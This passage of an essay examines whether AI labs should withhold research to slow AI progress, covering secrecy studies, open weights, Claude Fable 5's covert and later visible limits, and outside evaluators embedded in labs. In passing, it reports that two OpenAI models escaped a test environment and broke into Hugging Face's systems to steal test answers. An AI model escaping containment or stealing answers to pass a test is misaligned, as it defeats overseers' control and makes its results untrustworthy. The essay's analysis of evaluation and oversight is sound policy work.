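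Fiona Murray and colleagues examined a case where access improved, in *Of Mice and Academics* (2016). DuPont controlled two techniques for engineering laboratory mice and attached conditions to their use that many academics disliked. In 1998 and 1999, the US National Institutes of Health reached agreements with DuPont that let academics use and share the mice much more freely. Murray and colleagues compared citations to the papers that had first described these mice with citations to papers about mice that the agreements didn't cover. They found that greater openness significantly increased follow-on research, and that much of the increase came from researchers who pursued new directions.

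During the Second World War, the US government ordered inventors to keep about 11,000 patent applications secret, many of them in radar, electronics and synthetic materials. It lifted nearly all the orders when the war ended. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2023), Daniel Gross found that the orders kept sensitive technology out of public view, but also reduced later invention that built on the hidden work and limited its commercial use. The government could silence anyone who applied for a patent on the same idea, so a second inventor couldn't easily end the secrecy. An AI lab that withholds a finding can't stop its rivals from publishing the same one.

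*Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (2018), by Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger, studies how the First World War divided scientists into two camps that could hardly read each other's new work. A boycott of German and Austrian scientists continued after the war. After 1914, scientists who had relied on leading research from the other camp published fewer papers in top journals than those who had relied on research from home. They also produced less work that earned Nobel nominations, and fewer of the new scientific terms they introduced later appeared in patents. Scientists who had relied on the best 1 percent of research lost twice as much productivity as those who had relied on the best 3 percent. If AI research is similar, withholding a few leading findings could slow progress more than withholding thousands of ordinary papers.

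These studies compare groups, however, so they don't measure the loss to science as a whole. A biologist who avoided Celera's genes could study other genes, and an AI researcher who lacks one method can work on another. Top journals print a limited number of papers, so when one scientist fell behind, another may have taken the space. Celera and DuPont also imposed prices and conditions on material that people knew about, whereas the people who would use a secret method may not know it exists. Williams and Bhaven Sampat later found that gene patents had no measurable effect on follow-on research, perhaps because a patent publishes the invention it protects.

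### Which claims fit together

Objectors who cite these studies to show the harms of secrecy also give the other side evidence that publishing findings speeds up AI. It is inconsistent to claim that withholding a particular method from frontier labs would slow them badly and also gain no time.

The two claims can both be true if they concern different people or different amounts of secrecy.

| Claims held together | Consistent? | Effect on the acceleration argument |
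|---|---|---|
| Silence about a method slows frontier labs badly, and it gains no time | No | None, until the objector drops one claim |
| One lab's silence changes little, but silence by the whole field would slow it greatly | Yes | The speed-up premise is weak for a lab acting alone and strong for a shared policy |
| Frontier labs soon rediscover a method, but universities wait much longer | Yes | The premise is weak, and science still bears a cost |
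| Silence slows frontier labs, but slower progress isn't safer | Yes | The premise stands, and the dispute moves to lost time or to the balance |

The objectors' strongest version is the one about universities, because it explains how withholding a finding could set science back considerably while barely slowing AI. A rival lab can spend millions of dollars on experiments, find the same method and also keep it secret. University researchers may then wait years for a method that every frontier lab is using. The history of R1 fits this pattern until DeepSeek chose to publish. If everyone rediscovered the method at once, science would also lose only those few months, and the complaint would be minor.

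The objection that withholding a finding slows universities but not frontier labs works only if the labs don't depend much on outside research. If university research feeds into frontier models, whatever slows the universities eventually slows the labs too. The more an objector credits academics with driving AI progress, the harder it is to claim that shutting them out gains no time. Defenders of restraint face a similar problem, because they can't argue that silence delays powerful AI by years while reassuring academics that someone else will publish the method in a few months.

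As with RLHF, quick rediscovery lowers both *s* and *c*. It therefore favours publishing mainly when outside safety researchers would wait longer for the finding than rival labs would.

### The claim that open models slow the frontier

In 2026, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, challenged the premise that releasing open weights speeds up AI. He called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", according to cloudmagazin (2026). He thought open models speed up the adoption of capable AI about as much as closed ones do. But he argued that they slow progress at the frontier, because investors have less reason to pay for an expensive training run if a free competitor will soon match the result.

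The argument depends on when labs make their money. In a passage that Willison (2026) reproduced, Ball wrote that a new model earns well for only a few months, until competition cuts the profit. If an open model arrives after three months instead of nine, the lab has much less time to recover its costs. Bostrom had raised a similar possibility about forcing companies to share ideas.

Open models are taking business from closed ones. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, had open weights in August 2026. The price of using a model as good as GPT-4 had fallen to about a sixtieth of what it was 45 months earlier, though better hardware and methods explain part of that.

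There is little sign so far that competition from open models has put investors off. Epoch AI found that capital spending by the largest cloud companies had quadrupled since the release of GPT-4 in 2023, and open models were close behind for much of that time. Llama 3.1, for example, was only 71 days behind at its release in July 2024, by Raschka's measure. Spending might have grown faster without this competition, so this doesn't refute Ball, but any slowing effect has been too weak to prevent a very large increase. A lab that expects a free competing model within three months may also respond by speeding up work on its next model.

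Nathan Lambert, a researcher who campaigns for open models, had already described an opposite effect. In *The ATOM Project* (2025), he argued that the United States needs strong open models because so much AI research builds on them. Researchers can take these models apart, retrain them and publish what they learn, and frontier labs can use the results. Open models slow frontier progress overall only if the lost investment outweighs this added research, and nobody has measured either well enough to say.

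Ball's mechanism also applies much less to a single paper than to a steady supply of free models. Investors care about whether competitors will keep catching up, and one published training method barely changes that expectation, though it would help every lab that used it. Someone can therefore accept Ball's conclusion about weights and still think that publishing methods speeds up AI. If Ball is right, restricting open weights to slow the frontier could speed it up instead, though it might still reduce misuse.

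### How much progress comes from algorithms

Withholding methods could do little to slow AI if models improved mainly because companies bought more chips. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argued the reverse in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He was responding to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to limit AI development according to how well models predict text. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training, including some that advanced the frontier. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that he attributed this to rapid progress in algorithms.

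According to 机器之心, Kaplan wrote that such progress had dominated the growth of models' abilities in recent years. A developer might even stay at the frontier without exceeding 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a single training run. Epoch AI's data on other companies also suggest this. In January 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch's index, almost level with the 150 that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored on its release less than six months earlier. Epoch estimates that Kimi used about an eleventh as much computing power as GPT-5, though its estimate for GPT-5 is speculative.

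This strengthens the speed-up premise in one way, because it means that much of the progress comes from things a lab could withhold. But Kaplan also called computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since labs need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. A rival with plenty of computing power can test thousands of ideas and may find a hidden method quickly. Universities don't have enough to do this, which again suggests that secrecy delays academics more than frontier labs.

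It also matters what kind of discovery produces the gains. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public recipes and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 12.0, while better model designs and training procedures cut it by a factor of 3.7. A new way of filtering text may therefore speed up AI more than a faster optimiser, although the optimiser seems more like the kind of discovery people worry about publishing.

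If the two factors multiply, public work alone made training about 44 times more efficient in six years, or a little under twofold a year. That is well below the threefold to 60-fold estimates for the field. Secret methods might explain some of the difference, but so might scale, since Patel and Han's largest runs used about 10<sup>19</sup> operations, ten million times fewer than 10<sup>26</sup>. Their experiment also left out reinforcement learning, which accounted for the difference between GPT-4o and o1.

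Kaplan's disclosure worried some people who wanted to slow AI without secrecy. In a pseudonymous comment, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) discussed Plan A, a proposal for countries to monitor every computing cluster large enough to train dangerous models. Researchers could then publish their algorithms safely, because nobody could use them at scale without being noticed. But if frontier models need less computing power than people had assumed, someone could soon use the published methods to build something dangerous on smaller, unmonitored clusters. Another commenter pointed out that Kaplan had described most of the year's Claude models, not all, so the most capable ones may have needed more computing power.

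Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* describes an earlier version of the same worry. Its author had opposed OpenAI's original plan to be open because he expected advanced AI to consist of algorithms that could leak, letting anyone who had them run a frontier lab. He became less worried about open weights once it was clear that training also took enormous computing power, since people who download a model can use it but can't improve on it. That reassurance weakens as training gets cheaper, and published methods help make it cheaper.

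## Who may decide that AI should advance more slowly

Even if withholding a finding would slow AI, and slower progress would make the world safer, objectors can still ask who gave one company the right to choose the pace. Its choice affects patients waiting for new drugs, researchers in other countries and everyone exposed to the danger. None of them elected the company's managers, and none can appeal its decision. Konwinski's complaint about a "permissioned frontier" was partly about this. On this view, the premises of the acceleration argument might show that the field ought to slow down, but not that any particular lab has the right to slow it.

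The objection is weakest against an author who just doesn't publish, because everyone else remains free to find and publish the same thing. Researchers who think AI is advancing too fast can hold back their own work without asking anyone, but they need some authority to stop other people's. A company comes closer to stopping others when it restricts something their work depends on, as Anthropic did in June 2026 when it limited what other developers could do with its newest model.

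### The limits on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, as its most capable model for the general public. The company openly restricted the model's help with cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered requests that involved these subjects, and users saw a notice saying so.

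Another restriction, on page 13 of the 319-page system card, covered requests for help with developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that carry out the main phase of training or designing AI chips. Fable 5 would give less effective help with these requests, and users would not know. In the original wording, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced, Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. Very few organisations build frontier models, so a limit could cover most of their requests and still affect almost none of the total traffic. The low figures therefore don't show that the restriction was minor.

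According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company was concerned about speeding up AI development overall, though it was uncertain how severe that risk was. It was particularly concerned about helping other developers build systems as risky as its own "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". It also said that its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and that enforcing the ban technically would avoid helping the developers most willing to break it.

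These reasons require different amounts of authority. Any company may refuse to help its competitors, and a contract is enough to justify that. The worry about developers with weaker safeguards is mainly about who builds powerful AI, as Sutskever's was in 2016. Only the worry about the overall pace concerns acceleration hazard itself and raises the question of who may decide for the whole field.

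Researchers protested within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that the critics included AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. The next day Anthropic said it would make the limits visible. A spokesperson apologised and told Goldman, "We made the wrong tradeoff." Requests about frontier development would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, like requests about cybersecurity.

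Anthropic also explained why it had hidden the limits, in a statement that Willison reproduced. People can probe a limit they can see, so a visible one has to be robust, which takes time. Hidden limits could be narrower, which let the company release the model quickly while wrongly flagging very few harmless requests. Anthropic warned that the visible limits might flag more harmless requests.

### Concealment and restriction

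Some protesters objected to being deceived, others to being refused, and many to both. Making the limits visible addresses only the complaint about deception.

In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Jonathon Ready (2026) explained how concealment harms small developers. Ready had trained models to rank search results for a travel app and couldn't tell where ordinary product work ended and frontier development began. If Claude gave bad advice, Claude might have made a mistake, the problem might have no solution, or Anthropic might be deliberately limiting Claude's help. After a plain refusal, Ready would at least have known to look for help elsewhere.

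Hidden limits can also distort research. Someone who tested Fable 5's skill at AI research might have published a score without knowing that the model had been weakened. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that critics were worried about this kind of academic testing. Officials who relied on such a score would underestimate how fast AI was advancing, which is hard to reconcile with wanting society to have time to prepare.

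Nathan Lambert called the policy "appalling", but much of his case against it was about concealment. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he accepted that Anthropic was entitled to restrict cybersecurity and biology openly, and asked why it hadn't treated AI research the same way. He later praised the quick reversal but thought it had not fully restored trust.

Willison also welcomed the end of the concealment, but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction entirely. Jeremy Howard objected that Anthropic was still using its best model for its own frontier research while hindering others who tried to do the same. He expected the frontier to keep advancing and the imbalance of power to grow. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, argued that concentrating these abilities in a few hands slows scientific progress and is bad for humanity overall.

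Howard's point is the most damaging to Anthropic's claim about pace, because the best sign of a lab's motive is whether it uses what it denies to others. Anthropic can consistently use the model itself while worrying about developers with weaker safeguards, but that worry amounts to a claim that Anthropic should stay ahead, and other developers have even less reason to let Anthropic judge that. Dean Ball, then at a think tank, wrote that the "secret sabotage" policy greatly strengthened the argument that labs use safety to justify monopoly.

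Such a restriction is also likely to cover more than its makers intend. On June 10, Fable 5 switched to the older model when asked "What is protein?", according to Understanding AI. A filter that mistook safety research for frontier development would slow the very research that restraint is supposed to protect.

The episode is only partly a precedent for withholding papers, because access to a tool is not publication. Anthropic's limits hid no finding, and researchers could still publish everything they knew about training models. The norm Merton described covers discoveries and doesn't oblige a company to sell its services to everyone. A company can also lift a limit later or waive it for particular customers, but nobody can recall a published method.

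In another respect, limiting a tool is more intrusive than withholding a paper, which leaves other people's work as it was. A lab that secretly weakens a tool interferes with work its customers are paying it to support. Someone can therefore condemn the hidden limits on Fable 5 and still think that a lab may withhold a cheaper training method. One can also consistently think that Anthropic may turn away any customer it likes but ought to share its discoveries.

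### The unilateralist's curse

Defenders of restraint can fairly answer the complaint about authority by pointing out that a lab that publishes is also deciding for everyone. If five labs have found the same training method and four keep quiet, the fifth can still give it to the whole world, even though the people who would bear the risk didn't elect that lab either.

Bostrom and two colleagues named this problem the unilateralist's curse. It arises when each member of a group can take a step that affects everybody, and they disagree about whether the step is a good idea. If they all act on their own judgment, the most optimistic member decides for the rest. This can happen even if every member is well informed and means well.

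For example, suppose that publishing the method would do more harm than good, and that each of the five labs has a 20 percent chance of wrongly thinking it would do more good. If they judge independently and act alone, there is a 67 percent chance that at least one will publish. If they all follow a majority vote, the chance of publication is about 6 percent.

Now suppose instead that publication would do more good than harm, and each of the five labs has a 20 percent chance of failing to see this. If they act alone, the chance that all five wrongly keep quiet is about 3 in 10,000. Under a majority vote, the chance of wrongly suppressing the method is again about 6 percent. Letting each lab publish without permission therefore makes mistaken secrecy much less likely than a vote would, but it makes mistaken publication more likely. People who think early powerful AI could cause a permanent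 catastrophe will prefer the vote, while those who doubt the balance premise will prefer to let each lab decide for itself.

The calculation assumes that the labs make independent mistakes, which is doubtful. They all profit from keeping methods secret, so they may all lean towards thinking secrecy is safer, and a vote would then reflect this shared bias instead of correcting it. A vote also wouldn't resolve the complaint about authority, since five companies have no more of a public mandate than one.

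A lab can partly correct for the unilateralist's curse without a vote. If it suspects that several rivals have made the same discovery and chosen not to publish, it has some reason to doubt its own optimism about publishing. But this is weak evidence, because the rivals may be keeping the method secret for profit, or may not have found it at all.

When only one company can supply a tool, the mistake is instead too much caution, because the most cautious person decides for everyone. Fable 5 was the most capable model available to the public when it came out, so researchers who lost its help couldn't get an equally good substitute. Once a rival offered a similar model without the limits, they could switch, and the least cautious supplier would be deciding again.

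The curse also applies to building AI. Any frontier lab can decide on its own to train a more powerful model, and the lab most confident in its safety measures is likely to go first. A lab that uses this argument against publishing should explain why it doesn't also count against its own next model. Anthropic gave a partial answer when it explained why it no longer commits to reducing its models' risk to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers do. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose the ability to do safety research.

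Competition between labs is a different problem from the unilateralist's curse. The curse comes from disagreement about the facts, and people who share a goal can reduce it by sharing what they know. Competition can push labs forward even when they agree about the danger, because each expects to lose if it stops alone. The classic version of this problem is the prisoner's dilemma, which Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* names in its title. Talking doesn't solve it unless the labs can also trust or verify one another's promises.

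### Review before publication

One way to avoid leaving the decision to a single author is to have others review risky work before publication. Machine-learning researchers have shown some support for this. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues contacted 3,030 researchers with papers at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading conferences. In September and October 2019, 524 of them, or 17 percent, answered at least part of the survey.

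The survey asked whether research institutions, including companies and universities, should practise "pre-publication review". This meant a strong norm or policy of serious, informed discussion about the ethical implications of publishing. Fifty-nine percent of respondents agreed (20 percent strongly and 39 percent somewhat). Researchers who knew more about AI safety, or thought it deserved higher priority, were more likely to agree.

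Zhang and colleagues also asked how openly researchers should share their work, asking each person about three of seven parts of it. Of those asked about a high-level description of the methods, 84 percent said researchers must always share it, but only 22 percent of those asked about the trained model said the same. Answers from academics and people in industry did not differ significantly.

For someone worried about acceleration, these answers are less encouraging than the 59 percent figure. Researchers were least willing to accept withholding the description of a method, which may be all a frontier lab needs. They were much more flexible about withholding trained models. The two results are compatible, because an institution can discuss every paper carefully and still publish them all.

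The survey went out during the dispute over GPT-2, which helps to explain the pattern. It asked about ethical implications in general, not about the speed of progress. It is also seven years old, and respondents were more likely than non-respondents to be academics. The survey is fair evidence that many researchers accept some review in principle, but not that they would accept it as a way to slow AI.

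Respondents also rated how much they would trust various organisations to shape advanced AI in the public interest, from 0 (no trust) to 3 (a great deal). Scientific associations and intergovernmental research organisations scored above 2, and the United Nations scored 1.74. Respondents had only moderate trust in most Western technology companies. Researchers might therefore accept a scientific body as a reviewer more readily than a single firm, though nobody asked them that directly.

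For its 2020 conference, NeurIPS asked authors to describe the impact of their work and rejected four papers on ethical grounds after advisers examined them. But a conference controls only its own programme, so authors can still post a rejected paper online.

Review also has a drawback specific to acceleration hazard. To assess a cheaper training method, an outside expert has to learn how it works, and many qualified experts work for rival labs, which would give them a strong incentive to use it. Papers on hacking hospitals don't usually raise this problem, because most reviewers have no wish to attack a hospital. Reviewers of training methods would need to be skilled enough to judge frontier research and independent of the companies that compete in it.

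### Institutions outside the labs

*Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, a June 2026 essay by Parth Asawa and Gonzalez, argues that almost everyone who understands the most capable AI systems now works for a company with a stake in the rules, so governments have to ask the labs how to regulate them. Asawa and Gonzalez think the debate offers a false choice between leaving powerful AI to a few labs and releasing powerful open models without adequate oversight, and they take both dangers seriously.

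Asawa and Gonzalez propose new nonprofit institutions that would do frontier research, instead of only testing what companies build. Governments, companies and philanthropists would fund them permanently. The institutions would study safety, train researchers and policymakers, and share knowledge from the frontier responsibly. Their scientists might examine the inside of a lab's model under secure conditions. Proper rules, rather than the lab's preferences, would determine who got access, what they could study and when their access could end.

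Asawa and Gonzalez compare this with medicine, where a company develops a drug but regulators and outside scientists help decide whether it is fit for use. They also cite nuclear weapons. Governments classified the designs, but enough independent scientists understood the physics to warn the public and dispute official policy. They say the comparison with AI is imperfect, but that AI is already worse off in one respect, because fewer and fewer people outside the labs have an equivalent understanding.

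This answers the complaint about authority more directly than a lab's promise to behave well. It also allows some restraint, since they accept that open science need not mean releasing every model or even the key secrets that distinguish one lab from another. A body of this kind could hear a lab's case for withholding a method and check the evidence in confidence.

Their plan doesn't say who would choose the people in charge, and an institution that depended on the labs for money and computing power might find it hard to overrule them. They note that the frontier labs began with similar aims, but the cost of research led them to create profit-making companies. The plan calls for permanent funding to prevent a repeat. They also want the new institutions to advance AI's capabilities and speed up innovation, so a defender of restraint might get a more legitimate decision-maker and still see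 AI arrive sooner.

Governments have a public mandate that neither labs nor nonprofits can claim, but a mandate doesn't guarantee good decisions. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) describes how the Trump administration restricted frontier models in the summer of 2026 with few rules and little transparency. Export controls forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 completely for several weeks, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Asawa and Gonzalez suggest that disagreements like these may come partly from miscommunication, which neutral experts could reduce.

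### Two letters in July 2026

In the last week of July 2026, two groups from the AI industry wrote letters asking the American government for seemingly opposite policies. One group wanted it to support open-weight models, and the other wanted it to help create ways to slow frontier AI. Neither letter is mainly about publishing papers.

| | *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* | *Pacing the Frontier* |
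|---|---|---|
| Date | July 24 | July 28 |
| Signed by | Companies and other organisations, more than 270 by August 3 | Employees of frontier AI companies, 1,324 by early August |
| Main request | Avoid premature restrictions on open models, and fund computing power and shared tools | Support an international effort to build the means of pacing automated AI development |
| What it concerns | Finished models that anyone can download | The speed at which AI systems may come to develop their successors |

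Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) began with 25 signatories, including Microsoft, NVIDIA, Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla. Amazon, Google and OpenAI joined later. The letter argues that open weights strengthen competition, give customers more control, and let many people look for a model's weaknesses. It concedes that developers lose control of weights after release, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. It defends distillation as a normal technique and says targeted laws and contracts should deal with unlawful copying.

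The letter doesn't address the acceleration argument, because it treats faster innovation as a benefit. It also calls for less openness than its title might suggest. It supports investment in shared datasets and tools but doesn't call on any company to reveal how it trains its models, so Google and OpenAI could sign it and still keep their best methods secret.

Anthropic didn't sign. Three days later, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026), it published a response saying it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. The company repeated its fears about cyberattacks, biological attacks and authoritarian governments, and called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation.

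*Pacing the Frontier* came out a week after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to a test. The signatories warned that AI may soon automate much of AI research, and that competition makes it hard for any one company to hold back. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. A copy of the list from the first day contains 1,134 people, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments*).

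They weren't asking anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause but wanted one to be possible later. Zvi Mowshowitz defended this in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, arguing that if governments and companies don't prepare, they will either fail to coordinate or have to use much worse methods.

A person can support both letters, and OpenAI as a company came close to doing so. It signed the letter on open weights, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had helped shape the wording of the other. Releasing the weights of a model somewhat behind the frontier is compatible with an international limit on how fast the frontier advances. The two would conflict if open models were close enough to the frontier that people outside the agreement could use them to automate AI research.

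*Pacing the Frontier* answers the objection about authority better than the other letter does. Its signatories work for the labs, but they asked governments to act together instead of claiming the right to set the pace themselves. An enforceable agreement would also address the competitive pressure that discourages any one lab from stopping alone. Like Plan A, it could leave researchers free to publish their methods.

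Tim Scott (2026), in *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, is suspicious of both letters. He argues that the first would spread the industry's products throughout the economy, while the second could make a few frontier companies indispensable in defining the dangers and writing the rules. Altman's account of how OpenAI helped with the wording partly supports this concern about the second letter. But the letter's request need not make those companies indispensable if governments can get expert advice from outside them.

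## Whether delay or limited access meets the objections

Labs have options between publishing a finding immediately and keeping it secret permanently. A lab that discovers how to halve the cost of training could publish the method after six months. It could also announce the saving without explaining it, let chosen researchers use the resulting model, or let outsiders inspect the work at its offices. Each option answers only some of the objections to restraint, and different options answer different objections.

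### How the four arrangements work

Under a fixed delay, the lab names a date in advance and publishes everything when it comes. DeepMind's six-month wait for strategic papers is the closest example. Without a set date, a delay can last indefinitely. The EFF criticised OpenAI in 2019 for withholding GPT-2 without setting one. OpenAI also commits to no strict timeline for disclosing flaws it finds in other companies' software, and may publish if, for example, the vendor gives permission. An open-ended delay can work for a flaw, because the vendor can repair it, but a delay meant to slow AI needs a date.

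A lab can also publish a result without explaining how it was achieved. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 gave test scores but not the training method. In November 2026 the company released figures on the perplexity of its models over time, and Mowshowitz (2026) called this an excellent sign in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Such figures can help a government judge how fast AI is improving, and rivals probably learn little from them about how to keep up.

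Structured access means letting chosen people use or study a model under set conditions without releasing it. Shevlane examined an early case, GPT-3, which OpenAI offered through an online platform instead of as a download. The company kept the model on its own computers, so it could turn users away or change the rules. Researchers sometimes get more access than customers do. For example, OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4.

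Shevlane treats structured access as one of many "knowledge-control regimes", the scholar Stephen Hilgartner's term for legal or informal arrangements that determine who may see, use or pass on knowledge. If a scientist has a right to see the data behind an experiment, the people who ran it have a duty to share the data. At the big AI conferences, nobody owns the ideas in a paper, and authors can demand only a citation from those who use them. People with structured access usually have permission but no such right, and the lab has no duty to renew that permission.

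Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside the lab, with access to some of its records, staff and unfinished models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model comes too late. A model can do damage while only the company is using it, and some risks depend on the company's monitoring as much as on the model. Apollo Research, which was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, added that testing the finished model could not have caught the problem behind the break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

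| Objection | Fixed delay | Result without recipe | Structured access | Embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared knowledge | Met when the delay ends | Not met | Mostly not met | Mostly not met |
| Checking | Met, but late | Met for a proof, not for a claim about training | Met for much of a model's behaviour | Met inside the lab, while readers rely on the evaluator |
| Concentration | The lab's lead is limited to the delay | Not met | Others can use the model but not learn how to build it | Not met, though a few more people understand the systems |
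| Safety research | Outsiders wait | Little help | Helps if researchers can look inside the model | Helps with the lab's own models |
| Legitimacy | The lab picks the date | The lab picks what to show | The lab picks the users | The lab picks the evaluators |

### The price of a fixed delay

A delay can slow AI as much as permanent secrecy does, while harming science much less. Suppose, as before, that rivals would find the method in four months anyway and that it would make the whole field's research 10 percent faster. Permanent secrecy would then slow AI by about 11 days, and so would a six-month delay, because rivals would already have the method when the delay ended. University researchers would wait six months for the method, when they might otherwise have waited years.

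Secrecy gains more when rediscovery might be slow. If there is a 20 percent chance that rivals would need three years to rediscover a finding, permanent secrecy gains 29 days on average, while the six-month delay gains only about 12 because it ends well before the three years do. The lab won't know in advance how quickly rivals will rediscover its finding. Anyone defending a longer delay therefore has to argue that the particular method is hard to rediscover, but the evidence from o1 and R1 suggests that well-funded rivals are quick.

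Six months is still a long time in this field. Google had released its language model BERT less than half a year before the dispute over GPT-2, and the EFF wrote that BERT had already led to waves of new research. A six-month delay would have postponed that research, including any work on safety. If the leading labs delayed every method by six months, everyone else would stay six months behind, though a lack of computing power would still hold universities back more.

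### What evaluators have found inside a lab

Work on Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, is the best evidence so far that outsiders can check something a lab won't publish. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research (METR, 2026). METR saw private material as well as Anthropic's report, and judged the evidence in the report inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a survey of too few people and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests.

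In a public document in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version, which METR read, put the central estimate just below a doubling and said that the company might plausibly have passed that point. In a bigger assessment that autumn, most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them.

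METR also disagreed publicly with Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Without access, nobody outside the company could have made that judgment with much confidence.

Readers can't check METR's reasoning, however, because Anthropic redacted so much of the evidence. METR could disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and that METR thought they left readers relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". So the evidence people would need to judge how fast AI was accelerating stayed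 secret, partly because it might speed up other labs.

Redaction doesn't always do this much damage. Early in 2026 METR studied the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, none of the four companies removed anything important to the report's conclusions. That study was about whether agents might misbehave, while the autumn one was about how quickly a lab was getting better at building AI. An embedded evaluator can probably publish a good deal about danger, but much less about the capability findings central to the acceleration argument.

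### The terms on which evaluators publish

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators access close to what an employee has. The detailed terms came later and differ a lot.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) explains that the company uses evaluators instead of publishing everything because some information would help malicious people and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that METR's team got company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk staff.

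A month later OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out each group's own conditions. Mowshowitz compared Goodfire's role to contract work because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

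| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| What the lab can redact | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
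| Further limits | No veto for the lab | Nothing learned from staff unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently | No published results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| What the evaluator can say about redactions | Whether it thinks they were justified | How they affect its conclusions | Whether they significantly affected its conclusions |

Anthropic's terms look the most generous, but one of the narrow categories it can redact is model architecture, which might well cover a capability finding. In the autumn assessment, which began in August, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication.

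Transluce's terms are the clearest example of how a lab can submit to checking and still control it. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce may report what OpenAI refused, and the full text goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody besides the managers will read it. But Transluce can't publish what it learns about the internal models, which outsiders can't test. It says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

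Other researchers were blunter. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed able to talk to its staff (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Even Apollo's team has to tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee it hasn't approved. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

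The labs had wanted more control than they got. On October 13 Reuters reported, citing two people who knew about the negotiations, that until at least October 5 both companies had sought strict control over what evaluators could publish. According to Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, the companies feared that embedded evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals, and they discussed having staff watch the evaluators and banning them from working at two labs at once. Anthropic answered that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it reviews and signs off new evaluators' reports while they learn. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports and usually removed only secret details.

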